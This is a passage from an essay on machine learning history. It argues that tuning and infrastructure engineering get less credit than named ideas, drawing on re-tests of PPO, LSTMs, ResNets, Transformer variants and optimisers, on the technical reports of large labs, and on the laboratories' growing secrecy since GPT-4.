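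The tuning wasn't quite equal either. The researchers searched for the best combination of code-level changes for the improved TRPO and for PPO without clipping, but standard PPO used the set in OpenAI's code. They acknowledge that PPO might have done better with more tuning. The original comparison had a similar but larger imbalance, in PPO's favor.

Later work supports the general finding. According to the same survey, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained 250,000 agents and found that rescaled observations, the starting weights and the falling learning rate accounted for most of the variation in results. Huang and colleagues listed 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now teaches students that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

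PPO still deserves some credit for its central idea. It avoids TRPO's expensive calculations, and the experiments compared rewards, not costs.

### Earlier and later re-tests

A similar case arose in language modelling in 2017. The standard network for text was then the LSTM, a 1997 design that processes one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Several newer designs had beaten it in published tests. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned the LSTM and two of the newer designs with Vizier, Google's automatic tuning service. They scored each network by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better.

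On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, a rival design called the recurrent highway network had a published perplexity of 65.4 with 24 million weights. The best comparable LSTM in the literature had 69.0 with slightly more weights. After Melis and colleagues tuned both designs, the highway network improved to 62.2 and the LSTM to 58.3. The older LSTM design had gone from 3.6 points behind to 3.9 ahead, and they considered a gap of 1.0 statistically solid. They think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". The LSTM also won on a second collection of text, but the two designs were practically level on a third.

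Lipton and Steinhardt cite this result and suggest that the field might have learned more from the details of the tuning than from the new architectures. Tuning a four-layer LSTM with Vizier took about 1,500 trials, an amount of computing that few university groups could have afforded.

Image recognition research has separated the effects of design and training more cleanly. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) started with a 200-layer version of the 2015 ResNet that correctly labeled 79.0% of ImageNet pictures. Better training methods alone raised this to 82.2%, and two small design changes then raised it to 83.4%, so training accounted for roughly three quarters of the improvement. Their final family of ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNets, a celebrated newer design, and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's chips.

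Many parts of the training recipe have their own names, such as label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming too sure of its labels, and RandAugment, which distorts the training pictures. But the largest single gain, 1.5 points of accuracy, came from a change with no name of its own, lowering the weight decay setting, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. Part of that gain reversed an earlier loss. Bello and colleagues had just added dropout, which randomly switches off units, and accuracy had fallen by 0.3 points because the network now had too many restraints. When improvements are added one after another, their order partly determines which one gets the credit.

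Researchers have proposed more improvements to the Transformer than to any of these designs. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 of them in one codebase at Google, on a model with 223 million weights, and barely changed the training settings. Most did not help. The ones that did were mostly small changes, or made the model larger or slower, or had originated in the same codebase. That last group suggests that some ideas depend on unreported details of the software they were developed in.

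Fixed settings can be unfair to a new method, so Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations of one modification, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than their first configuration, and even the best fell short of the ordinary Transformer. To check their code for mistakes, they also wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was right.

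Some changes did improve results in the same test. SwiGLU, a small change to the Transformer's internal formula, raised the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 71.7 to 76.0 while barely slowing the model. RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep signals at a steady size, improved the scores and made the model about 5% faster. Both are now standard in open models such as Llama. Mixture-of-experts designs, which give a model many more weights but use only some of them for each word, also did well.

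In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications (their stated total of 20 includes the unmodified model). They first trained the baseline three times to measure how much scores vary by chance. At 1.2 billion weights, six modifications seemed to help, seven made no clear difference and six did harm. But 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold carry a 62% chance of at least one false success. After they corrected for this, only two improvements remained statistically significant, and training with one of them repeatedly broke down at 3 billion weights.

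The full results are less bleak. All seven promising candidates that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline at that size, though most of these results came from single runs. Zhao and colleagues also gave every method the same settings, so their tests could not show the benefit of a modification that needed different ones. HyperConnections, one of the failures, had a positive result in a much larger model, and their shared code could accommodate only a reduced version of the method.

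Karpathy's re-run of LeCun's 1989 network, which read handwritten digits, separates newer methods from more data. The original images seem to have been lost, so he shrank pictures from MNIST, a later collection, to the old size. His copy of the network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test digits. He then applied techniques from the following 33 years:

| Change | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
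| Modern error measure | 87 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to a pixel, longer training | 43 |
| Dropout and a simpler activation function, longer training | 32 |

The newer methods removed 61% of the mistakes. Without them, training longer on seven times as much data reduced mistakes from 82 to 54, or by 34%. Combining the newer methods with the extra data left 24 mistakes. Differences of a few mistakes could be luck, but the methods clearly did more than the data in this test. Several of those methods are named ideas. A miniature vision Transformer, however, couldn't match the old design at this size.

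In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Karpathy concluded that computing infrastructure and software had set the upper limit on progress for decades. His experiment supports this only indirectly. The 1989 run took three days on a workstation and his copy took 90 seconds on a laptop, but he kept the network small throughout. The newer methods would have lengthened the original run to almost twelve days, and he thought large further gains would have required a bigger computer.

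### The contest to replace AdamW

The most thorough recent test concerns optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's weights. AdamW has been the default optimiser for language models for years. Inventors of rival optimisers have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 3 times as fast, yet until recently few developers switched.

Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that other optimizers had been compared against a poorly tuned AdamW. Many papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. For a model with 100 million weights, the team found that changing this one number made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for rival optimizers.

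They then tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW. For each one they varied a single setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the error, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for small models and used the results to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion weights. They measured each rival's speed by how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same error. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the best was about 1.1 times as fast. At that size the improvement no longer showed up in benchmark scores, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon, a leading rival, averaged 66.98.

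Differences in how AdamW was tested help explain the earlier claims. SOAP's inventors had tuned AdamW separately for their comparison, and their claim of 1.4 came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but a flaw in their infrastructure affected the verdict on Sophia. The program that fed text to their model did not shuffle it fully, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. In the Stanford setup, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

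Hardware may have affected how Muon ranked. Semenov and colleagues, who ran a similar comparison at the same time, ranked two other optimisers above it. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size, the amount of text used for each update to the model. Wen's team had 128 of Google's chips, which only large batches could keep busy, while Semenov's team apparently had between one and eight GPUs, which may suit smaller batches.

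Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) soon challenged the finding that Muon's advantage fades with size. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they argued that good settings must change in a particular way as a network grows. With their rules, Muon and SOAP stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished, so poor tuning can hide a real gain as well as create a false one.

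These measurements are sensitive because error falls slowly as training compute grows. If error *L* is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is training compute, then a small relative change in *L* corresponds to a relative change in *C* that is 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in error looks like a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly bad learning rate can outweigh the effect of an optimiser.

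The newer optimisers have since done better in larger runs. At Nvidia, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with several billion weights on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. Both SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW, although the team first had to fix instabilities in SOAP that appeared with large batches. The developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all chose Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Here a named idea did outperform the older method, but by less than its early supporters claimed.

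Muon's advantage still depends on what is measured. Wen's team compared optimizers by the amount of training text they needed, reasoning that a good implementation of Muon adds less than 10% to the computing time of each step. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) measured time instead, on small models with one accelerator, and Muon's standard code took more than half of the training time. AdamW finished ahead on language and Muon on images. A developer who wants Muon's savings in practice therefore needs someone to write faster code for it. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that Muon reaches a lower error in pretraining, but that with enough pretraining data AdamW produces the better model after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

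### What equal conditions leave out

In most of these tests the unexpected winner was itself a named idea, so much of the credit moved from newer named ideas to older ones. The tuned LSTM, the retrained ResNet, the plain Transformer and AdamW all held up better against their intended successors than the literature had suggested.

Most of the ideas that did poorly in controlled tests had received little credit to begin with. Narang and colleagues pointed out that few of the modifications they tested had come into wide use, so practitioners had apparently already discounted many of the published gains. A history of the field isn't misleading for leaving those modifications out. PPO is more troubling because it became famous and its clipping got the credit.

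If nearly every change to the Transformer fails, that may only mean that the Transformer was hard to improve, so failed modifications don't show that the largest ideas were overrated. Judging the Transformer itself requires comparing it with what it replaced, and ablations by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that its gain over the LSTM was large and grew with training compute.

The tests are weakest as evidence about infrastructure, because a fair comparison gives both methods the same machines and software and so doesn't measure what these contribute. Choosing a learning rate or rescaling rewards is skilled work that rarely gets a name, but it isn't the same as building a cluster or keeping it running. Infrastructure mostly had a minor part in these studies, through Vizier, Sophia's badly shuffled text and Muon's slow code.

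## How systems work moved from papers to internal teams and technical reports

Most of the people who do the infrastructure work that such tests leave out work for large companies. The second premise of the complaint is that they often don't write that work up.

### Who does what

A large laboratory divides infrastructure work among several teams. One of them operates the cluster and decides which machines are fit to use. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a reasoning model, describes the routine. A new machine undergoes long stress tests on its own, then tests with the other machines in its rack. The scheduler may give it work only after it passes both. If its memory later produces errors or its network link keeps dropping, monitoring software withdraws it, and it must pass the same tests again after repair.

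Other engineers split the training job across the machines. For the largest Llama 3 model, Meta did this in four ways at once, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It divided single tables of weights between GPUs, gave different GPUs different layers, cut long texts into pieces, and had many groups of GPUs work on different texts in parallel. Some of these splits need far more traffic between GPUs than others, so Meta's engineers kept the one that needs the most inside a single server, where connections are fastest, and ran the one that needs the least across the wider network.

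At Microsoft, a low-level routine that prepared data for the experts, or separate parts, of a mixture-of-experts model used just 10% of the available memory bandwidth. Engineers replaced it with one that used about 80%, which made training 3% faster overall.

People who work on data pipelines fix problems that look even smaller. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a search pattern that split long numbers into groups of three digits and could take minutes on a document with a very long string of digits. The team replaced it with a three-step version that gives the same result for numbers of up to 510 digits and doesn't stall on longer ones.

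Somebody also has to watch the run, because a fault may slow it down or corrupt its numbers without stopping it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that in a run on 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by bad numbers to seven machines. Finding the causes took between several hours and several days. OpenAI's staff discussed similar problems in a recorded talk about GPT-4.5, a very large model from 2025. Lockwood, who used to design training clusters at Microsoft, quotes the talk at length in *GPT 4.5*. One speaker recalled a crash that happened only once in every hundred or thousand steps. It would have been easy to dismiss, but the team kept looking for the cause.

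### Why so little of it becomes a paper

Much of this knowledge is specific to one kind of machine. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 whose links between chips were slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the engineers avoided splitting individual tables of weights between GPUs during training because doing so requires a lot of traffic over those links. Meta, which had ordinary H100s, did split its tables this way.

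The American company Arcee AI had an even more local problem while building its model Trinity Large on 2,048 brand-new Nvidia B300 GPUs. Early test versions of PyTorch 2.10 did not fully support the chip, and later ones ran slowly on it. Its engineers did a binary search through the versions until they found one that worked well. This was sensible, but few people would probably need to read a paper about it a year later.

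The knowledge also goes out of date. Faulty GPUs caused roughly a third of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, but only 7.4% in the 32,000-GPU run, where faults in the GPUs' memory were the leading cause. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 new accelerators that had 5.52 disruptions a day when first used. New types of failure kept appearing, and alarms designed for mature hardware often missed them. Better software can also make a team's experience obsolete within weeks. In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, the developers who restarted jobs by hand had a steadier run a month later, after improving their framework and saving the model more often.

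As with ByteRobust, outsiders can rarely check the findings. Microsoft accepted slower training to make its pretraining deterministic, meaning that two runs with the same hardware, settings and software produce exactly the same model. Few papers offer that much reproducibility, but checking it on the main run would require Microsoft's software and about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

The engineers may have little to gain from writing papers. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, describes specialists debugging new machines around the clock while their employer pays for the GPUs whether or not the run is making progress. He doesn't know many people who have done this once and would do it again. Microsoft AI judged its cluster by goodput, which is the ideal duration of a run divided by its actual duration, and gave every kind of failure an owner and an estimated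 cost. A team that tracks goodput can quantify improvements to shared systems, which Hutchinson and colleagues thought were hard to value. An engineer who raises goodput can then show a manager the result without publishing anything. This account of the incentives is a guess, since laboratories don't publish much about how they promote people.

### Longer author lists and GPT-4's list of roles

On a small team, the person who writes the fast code is usually an author, as Krizhevsky was. The Transformer paper of 2017 had eight authors, OpenAI's first GPT paper in 2018 had four, and its GPT-2 paper in 2019 had six. Author lists then grew quickly. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model had 67 authors, and Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 had 68. The Llama 3 report names more than 500 people, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000.

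Longer author lists can include infrastructure staff, but they also make authorship less informative. A reader can make a fair guess at what each of four authors did, but not at what each of 3,000 did. Many reference lists also leave out some of the authors. OpenAI's GPT-4 report names ten of PaLM's 67 authors and replaces the rest with "et al."

Developers now describe most large models in technical reports, usually without peer review. An engineer can describe a restart script without persuading a reviewer that it is novel, but the company has to be willing to publish the description.

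OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 but did publish who had done what. The part of its contributions page on pretraining names 18 core contributors with their titles. Ten of them have infrastructure titles:

- supercomputing lead
- infrastructure lead
- throughput lead
- infrastructure usability co-lead (two people)
- uptime and stability lead
- software correctness lead
- hardware correctness lead
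- Triton lead (Triton is a language for writing GPU code)
- model distribution, systems and networking lead

Another core contributor led the sourcing and processing of data. Six of the ten had also co-written OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code, which lists 58 authors. The longer lists below the leads include ten people under compute cluster scaling, 14 under distributed training infrastructure and eight under hardware correctness. The page also has headings for reliability engineering and for system administration and on-call support. The heading "Long context kernels" has one name under it.

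All 14 people listed under distributed training infrastructure are also listed under "training run babysitting", as are seven of the 15 under optimisation and architecture. Only one of the ten people under compute cluster scaling is, so that team looks more separate. Many of the people who worked on the model's design evidently also helped keep the training run going, so a history that sorts OpenAI's staff into researchers and engineers would misclassify them.

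Later accounts seem to make little use of these roles. When GPT-4 came out, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics covered the machines behind it in *As OpenAI releases GPT-4, Microsoft details Azure AI infrastructure behind it*. The article quoted Greg Brockman on the importance of designing supercomputers together with Microsoft. It identified him as OpenAI's president and co-founder, while the contributions page lists him as the infrastructure lead. Lockwood had worked on AI supercomputers himself, but his short history of them, which begins with GPT-4, mentions only one person, "a guy named Sam", meaning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lockwood gave the history as an eight-minute talk, which left little room for names.

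Amin Tootoonchian, GPT-4's systems and networking lead, has received more attention, but because of the talk about GPT-4.5. Lockwood quotes him explaining that no single cluster had enough computing power, so the company had to train across several, and that he would want better fault tolerance before another tenfold increase. GPT-4's contributions page lists his title but offers nothing to quote. These are only a few examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often later writers use the page. OpenAI also sorted people by role on the contributions page for o1, its first reasoning model, and included a heading for safety infrastructure.

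### What four developers disclosed

About six of the more than 90 pages in Meta's Llama 3 report cover training infrastructure. Besides the 419 unexpected failures, the training job had 47 planned stops, mostly for maintenance. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and staff had to do significant work by hand only three times. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. The report also includes details that would be hard to guess from outside. Training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day because the midday heat affected the GPUs. When tens of thousands of GPUs paused together to save a copy of the model, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts.

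Systems researchers soon began citing the failure count. *TrainMover* (2024) and *Mycroft* (2025) both introduce tools for coping with failures and cite Llama 3's interruptions to show why such tools are needed. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), presents them alongside failures in other training runs. The 419 interruptions are a stronger argument for a new tool than the three times Meta's staff had to step in.

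One of Meta's most quotable figures looks wrong. Its table of causes lists faulty GPUs as responsible for 148 of the 419 interruptions, or 30.1%, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The counts in the table add up to 419, so the mistake is probably in the percentage. If so, Meta's total for all GPU problems should be 64% instead of 58.7%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats the 30.1% two years later. A careful reviewer might have caught the error, but technical reports usually don't have reviewers.

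All these papers cite the Llama 3 report as a whole, so a citation database counts a reference to the table of failures the same way as a reference to the model's test scores. The engineers' work is getting cited, but the totals don't show how often.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) devotes about ten pages to infrastructure, twice as many as to the model's architecture. One method it describes, DualPipe, reduces the time GPUs sit idle when a model's layers are split among them. GPUs holding later layers must wait for the first results to reach them, and those holding earlier layers must wait for corrections to come back. DualPipe feeds data in from both ends of the line of GPUs and lets them calculate while other data is still travelling between machines.

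DeepSeek's abstract names the attention method, the mixture-of-experts design and a new way of balancing work between the experts, but not DualPipe or any other infrastructure method. The engineering appears there mainly as a low total of GPU hours, 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million, the number that made DeepSeek famous outside the field in early 2025. DeepSeek had warned, less memorably, that this figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

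Specialists noticed DeepSeek's engineering. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives DualPipe its own subsection. It notes that DualPipe must keep two copies of the model's weights, and that other researchers have since found that feeding data from both ends of the pipeline is unnecessary. So outsiders can sometimes test and improve this kind of work if its inventors describe it well enough.

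Readers still can't tell who did the systems work. DeepSeek lists about 150 people alphabetically under the single heading "Research & Engineering". But it does name about 30 data annotators, whose counterparts on ImageNet went uncredited.

In February 2025 DeepSeek also released much of its infrastructure code. This included DualPipe and two tools that Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1: DeepEP, which moves data between experts, and another that balances the load among them. Microsoft cited DeepEP and changed its model's shape to suit it. DeepEP can only move blocks of data whose size is a multiple of 512, so Microsoft reduced the input to each expert from 3,328 numbers to 3,072.

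Microsoft's report, which devotes about 15 of its 109 pages to systems, makes engineering its main theme. Its subtitle is "Building a Hill-Climbing Machine", and its abstract attributes progress to the ability to keep improving models rather than to any single model. The main run lost 51 hours to overhead, including 14 when training had stopped altogether and 6.5 spent repeating lost work. The largest loss, 18 hours, came from slowdowns while the run kept going, for example because of network trouble. A count of crashes like Meta's would miss those 18 hours. Despite this emphasis on engineering, Microsoft signed the report "The Microsoft AI Team" and included no section on who did what.

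The infrastructure section of Sirovatka and colleagues' report on Trinity Large is less than a page long. It mentions the search for a working version of PyTorch, recurring GPU faults that new firmware gradually reduced, and an alarm that went off if no training step finished within three minutes. Their abstract leaves all this out and features SMEBU, a new method for balancing work between experts.

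But the report does present one piece of data-loading code much like its other methods, with a name, a formula and an experiment, so other teams can cite it. The usual way of packing texts into batches can let a very long document take up too much of a batch. The team wrote a loader that draws pieces from many documents at random, called it the Random Sequential Document Buffer, and invented a measure of how uneven the batches were. In a small experiment the loader reduced unevenness by 46%, and the team added it partway through the main run.

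The report's author list also shows that infrastructure staff sometimes get credit. Sirovatka and Jaghouar, who are listed first, work for Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters. DatologyAI, which prepared all the pretraining data and generated more than eight trillion tokens of it, is listed as a single author, with the individual names in an appendix.

### Whether the premise is out of date

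For developers who publish technical reports, it is now too strong to say that infrastructure techniques go unwritten. Someone building a cluster today can read how Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft split up their models and kept them training. Reports from smaller projects add everyday detail. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training on 480 GPUs, with hardware problems almost every week and four spare machines kept ready to replace broken ones.

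The claim that systems work moved inside companies holds up better for the daily work of training models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions". Meta's logbook for OPT is the best-known example. It records more than 40 interruptions in a two-week period, according to the 2024 survey. A logbook can also preserve what engineers tried and abandoned, which a company has little reason to include in a report about a finished model.

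The premise also holds for individuals. OpenAI named the person responsible for GPT-4's uptime but didn't explain how the team kept it running, while DeepSeek and Microsoft explained their methods without saying who devised them. A historian would need both the name and the method from the same laboratory to credit an engineer with a particular advance.

Even basic facts about OpenAI's software are hard to find. Lockwood has pieced together part of it from a remark in a video, a page by the company behind a tool called Ray, and the GPT-3 paper. He knows that OpenAI used Ray to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not whether it has used Ray for training since. OpenAI's engineers may well have written excellent internal documents about this software, but outsiders can't tell an engineer whose employer kept a document private from one who never wrote anything down.

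## What laboratories stopped publishing after 2020

The third premise is that companies often withhold what their staff do write up. This is the easiest of the five to document, because several companies have announced the policy. But it supports the complaint about credit only if companies hide engineering more than ideas, which is much harder to establish.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper gives the model's size (175 billion weights), its number of layers, its learning rate and the amount of text behind each update. It also breaks down the training text by source, although it identifies two large collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2". OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. Each token costs about six operations per weight, two to run it through the network and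 four to work out the adjustments, so a reader can check the training compute:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The paper's appendix gives 3.14 × 10²³.

OpenAI published little about its infrastructure even when it was fairly open about its models. In the roughly 75 pages of the GPT-3 paper, two sentences cover the machines and how the engineers used them. They state that OpenAI split the model both within and across its layers and used Nvidia V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided. The paper doesn't give the number of GPUs, how long the run took or what broke. Yet people at the time knew how much work the infrastructure took. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a discussion among researchers, reports that one participant compared GPT-3 to a particle accelerator experiment, with separate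 teams to develop the algorithms and to build and maintain the computers.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and stated that its report would give no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. Without the model size and the number of tokens, nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation above.

"GPT-4 Technical Report" says that GPT-4 is a Transformer and that OpenAI fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Both are named ideas, and the report gives a reference for each. A historian working from the report alone would find two familiar names but almost nothing about how OpenAI built the model.

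OpenAI did describe one result of its infrastructure work. It called the development of infrastructure and optimisation methods that behave predictably at different scales "a core component" of the project. The engineers trained small models, fitted a curve to their errors, and extended it to predict GPT-4's final error. The curve was

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *L* is the error, *C* is training compute and *c* is the part of the error that more compute cannot remove. They made the prediction shortly after the main run began, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and it was accurate. But the published graph sets GPT-4's own compute to 1. Readers can see how well the method worked without learning how large the run was, and the report doesn't describe the software that made small runs such a good guide to large ones.

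OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding so much, competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to produce, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He also said "we were wrong" about the company's earlier openness.

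Some outsiders suspected another motive, avoiding copyright suits like those already filed against companies that had trained image generators on material from the web. Sutskever replied that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it kept the number of weights private. He didn't answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out having used pirated material.

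### Google's change of policy

Google had been unusually open. Its 2022 paper on PaLM reported that the model had 540 billion weights and was trained on 6,144 chips at 46.2% utilisation. It also described sudden jumps in the error that had interrupted training about 20 times.

In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot (2023) relayed that May. ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier. Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023 with a technical report that openly withheld the model's size and architectural details.

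Google, however, kept writing about infrastructure. Its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models revealed more about recovering from faults than about the networks themselves. It gave sizes for only the two smallest models and said little about the training data, but it explained that engineers kept spare copies of the model's state in the machines' memory, so a broken run could restart from one of those instead of from slower storage. According to the report, this raised the share of time that the largest job spent on useful work from 85% to 97%. The engineers also expected silent errors in the chips' arithmetic to affect training every week or two.

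Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*. When he asked the chief executive of another major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Daniel Zhang, who helped set up an index of companies' openness at Stanford, told him that large technology companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to explain how the most advanced models worked. A count of papers could easily miss this decline in what companies disclosed about those models.

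In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. DeepMind had by then absorbed much of Google's AI research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the main findings. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look worse than rival models. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing.

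A six-month embargo is long in this field, and another group may publish the same idea first, but the paper does eventually appear under its authors' names. The researchers' account suggests that internal review kept some other work from being published at all. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how many papers it stopped, or how many of them concerned infrastructure.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave much the same explanation in January 2026. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant some things could no longer be shared as openly, "which is a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". He thought the retreat from open research was one of the things slowing AI down.

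DeepMind may have lost staff because of the policy. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that the lab hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's analysts think the tighter rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. Staff whom Nolan interviewed also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, so it's hard to say how much the rules contributed.

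By 2026, companies differed in how much technical detail they published. Microsoft AI described its systems at length that June, while other companies released models with little technical information.

### An attempt to measure it

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much hardware it used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

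Much of the fall has causes other than increased secrecy. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), while five companies from 2024 dropped out, including that year's top scorer. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points, from about 55 to about 49, and the harder indicators must explain some of that drop.

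Even among those nine, the changes varied a lot. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, improved, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, but only 30% of the companies the researchers approached in 2025 agreed to submit one, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

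Individual disclosures avoid some of these problems. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs told the index in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its flagship model, and gave figures for energy and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, which no change in the indicators can explain, though it still had one of the highest scores. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI failed every indicator for basic information about the model itself, including its size and architecture, so they were withholding the details that might reveal a new idea.

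The index covers infrastructure in much less detail. Its nine compute indicators cover the hardware and computation a company used, the energy use and environmental impact, and how the company divided its compute between purposes. They don't cover how engineers split up the model or handled machine failures. A company could gain a point by publishing one number for training compute, but very little by describing its whole training system. DeepSeek had described its infrastructure in detail and released much of the code, and it still scored 32.

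Another approach would be to count each company's peer-reviewed papers. That would fit the concern John Ioannidis of Stanford raised in *Stealth Research* (2015) about biomedical companies, such as the blood-testing firm Theranos, that announced breakthroughs without publishing evidence that other scientists could check.

A measure that leaves out blog posts and technical reports would be a poor guide to what an AI company has revealed. It would count neither DeepSeek's detailed report on V3 nor OpenAI's guarded one on GPT-4.

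### Why a company might hide engineering first

Economists have surveyed firms about how they keep imitators away from their inventions. Richard Levin, Alvin Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research managers at American companies to rate several methods from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective) for *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh used a 1994 survey for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), in which nearly 1,500 industrial laboratories reported the share of their innovations for which each method had worked. Both surveys separated new products from new processes (better ways of making something).

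| Method | 1987: processes | 1987: products | 2000: processes | 2000: products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents (to prevent copying) | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23% | 35% |
| Being first | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38% | 53% |

Only the first of the two surveys shows that secrecy protects processes better than products, though people often cite both as evidence for this. A rival can buy a product and take it apart, but it can't easily get inside the factory. In the second survey, secrecy worked equally well for both. It was still the most effective method for processes, but only because the alternatives protected processes less well than products. A firm with a new process therefore had weaker protection left if the secret got out.

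Training infrastructure is a process in this sense. A chatbot's users can't tell how its developer restarted failed training jobs or balanced traffic between GPUs. If the surveys apply to AI, companies have good reason to keep such work secret.

A new training method is also a process, so users can't see which optimiser the developer chose. When a company offers its model only over the internet, they can't see the architecture either. The comparison best separates ideas from infrastructure when a company releases the model's weights. Anyone who downloads a Llama model can see that Meta used SwiGLU and RMSNorm, because the model won't run without them. The weights don't record the 419 failures in Llama 3's training run, which outsiders know about only because Meta chose to describe them.

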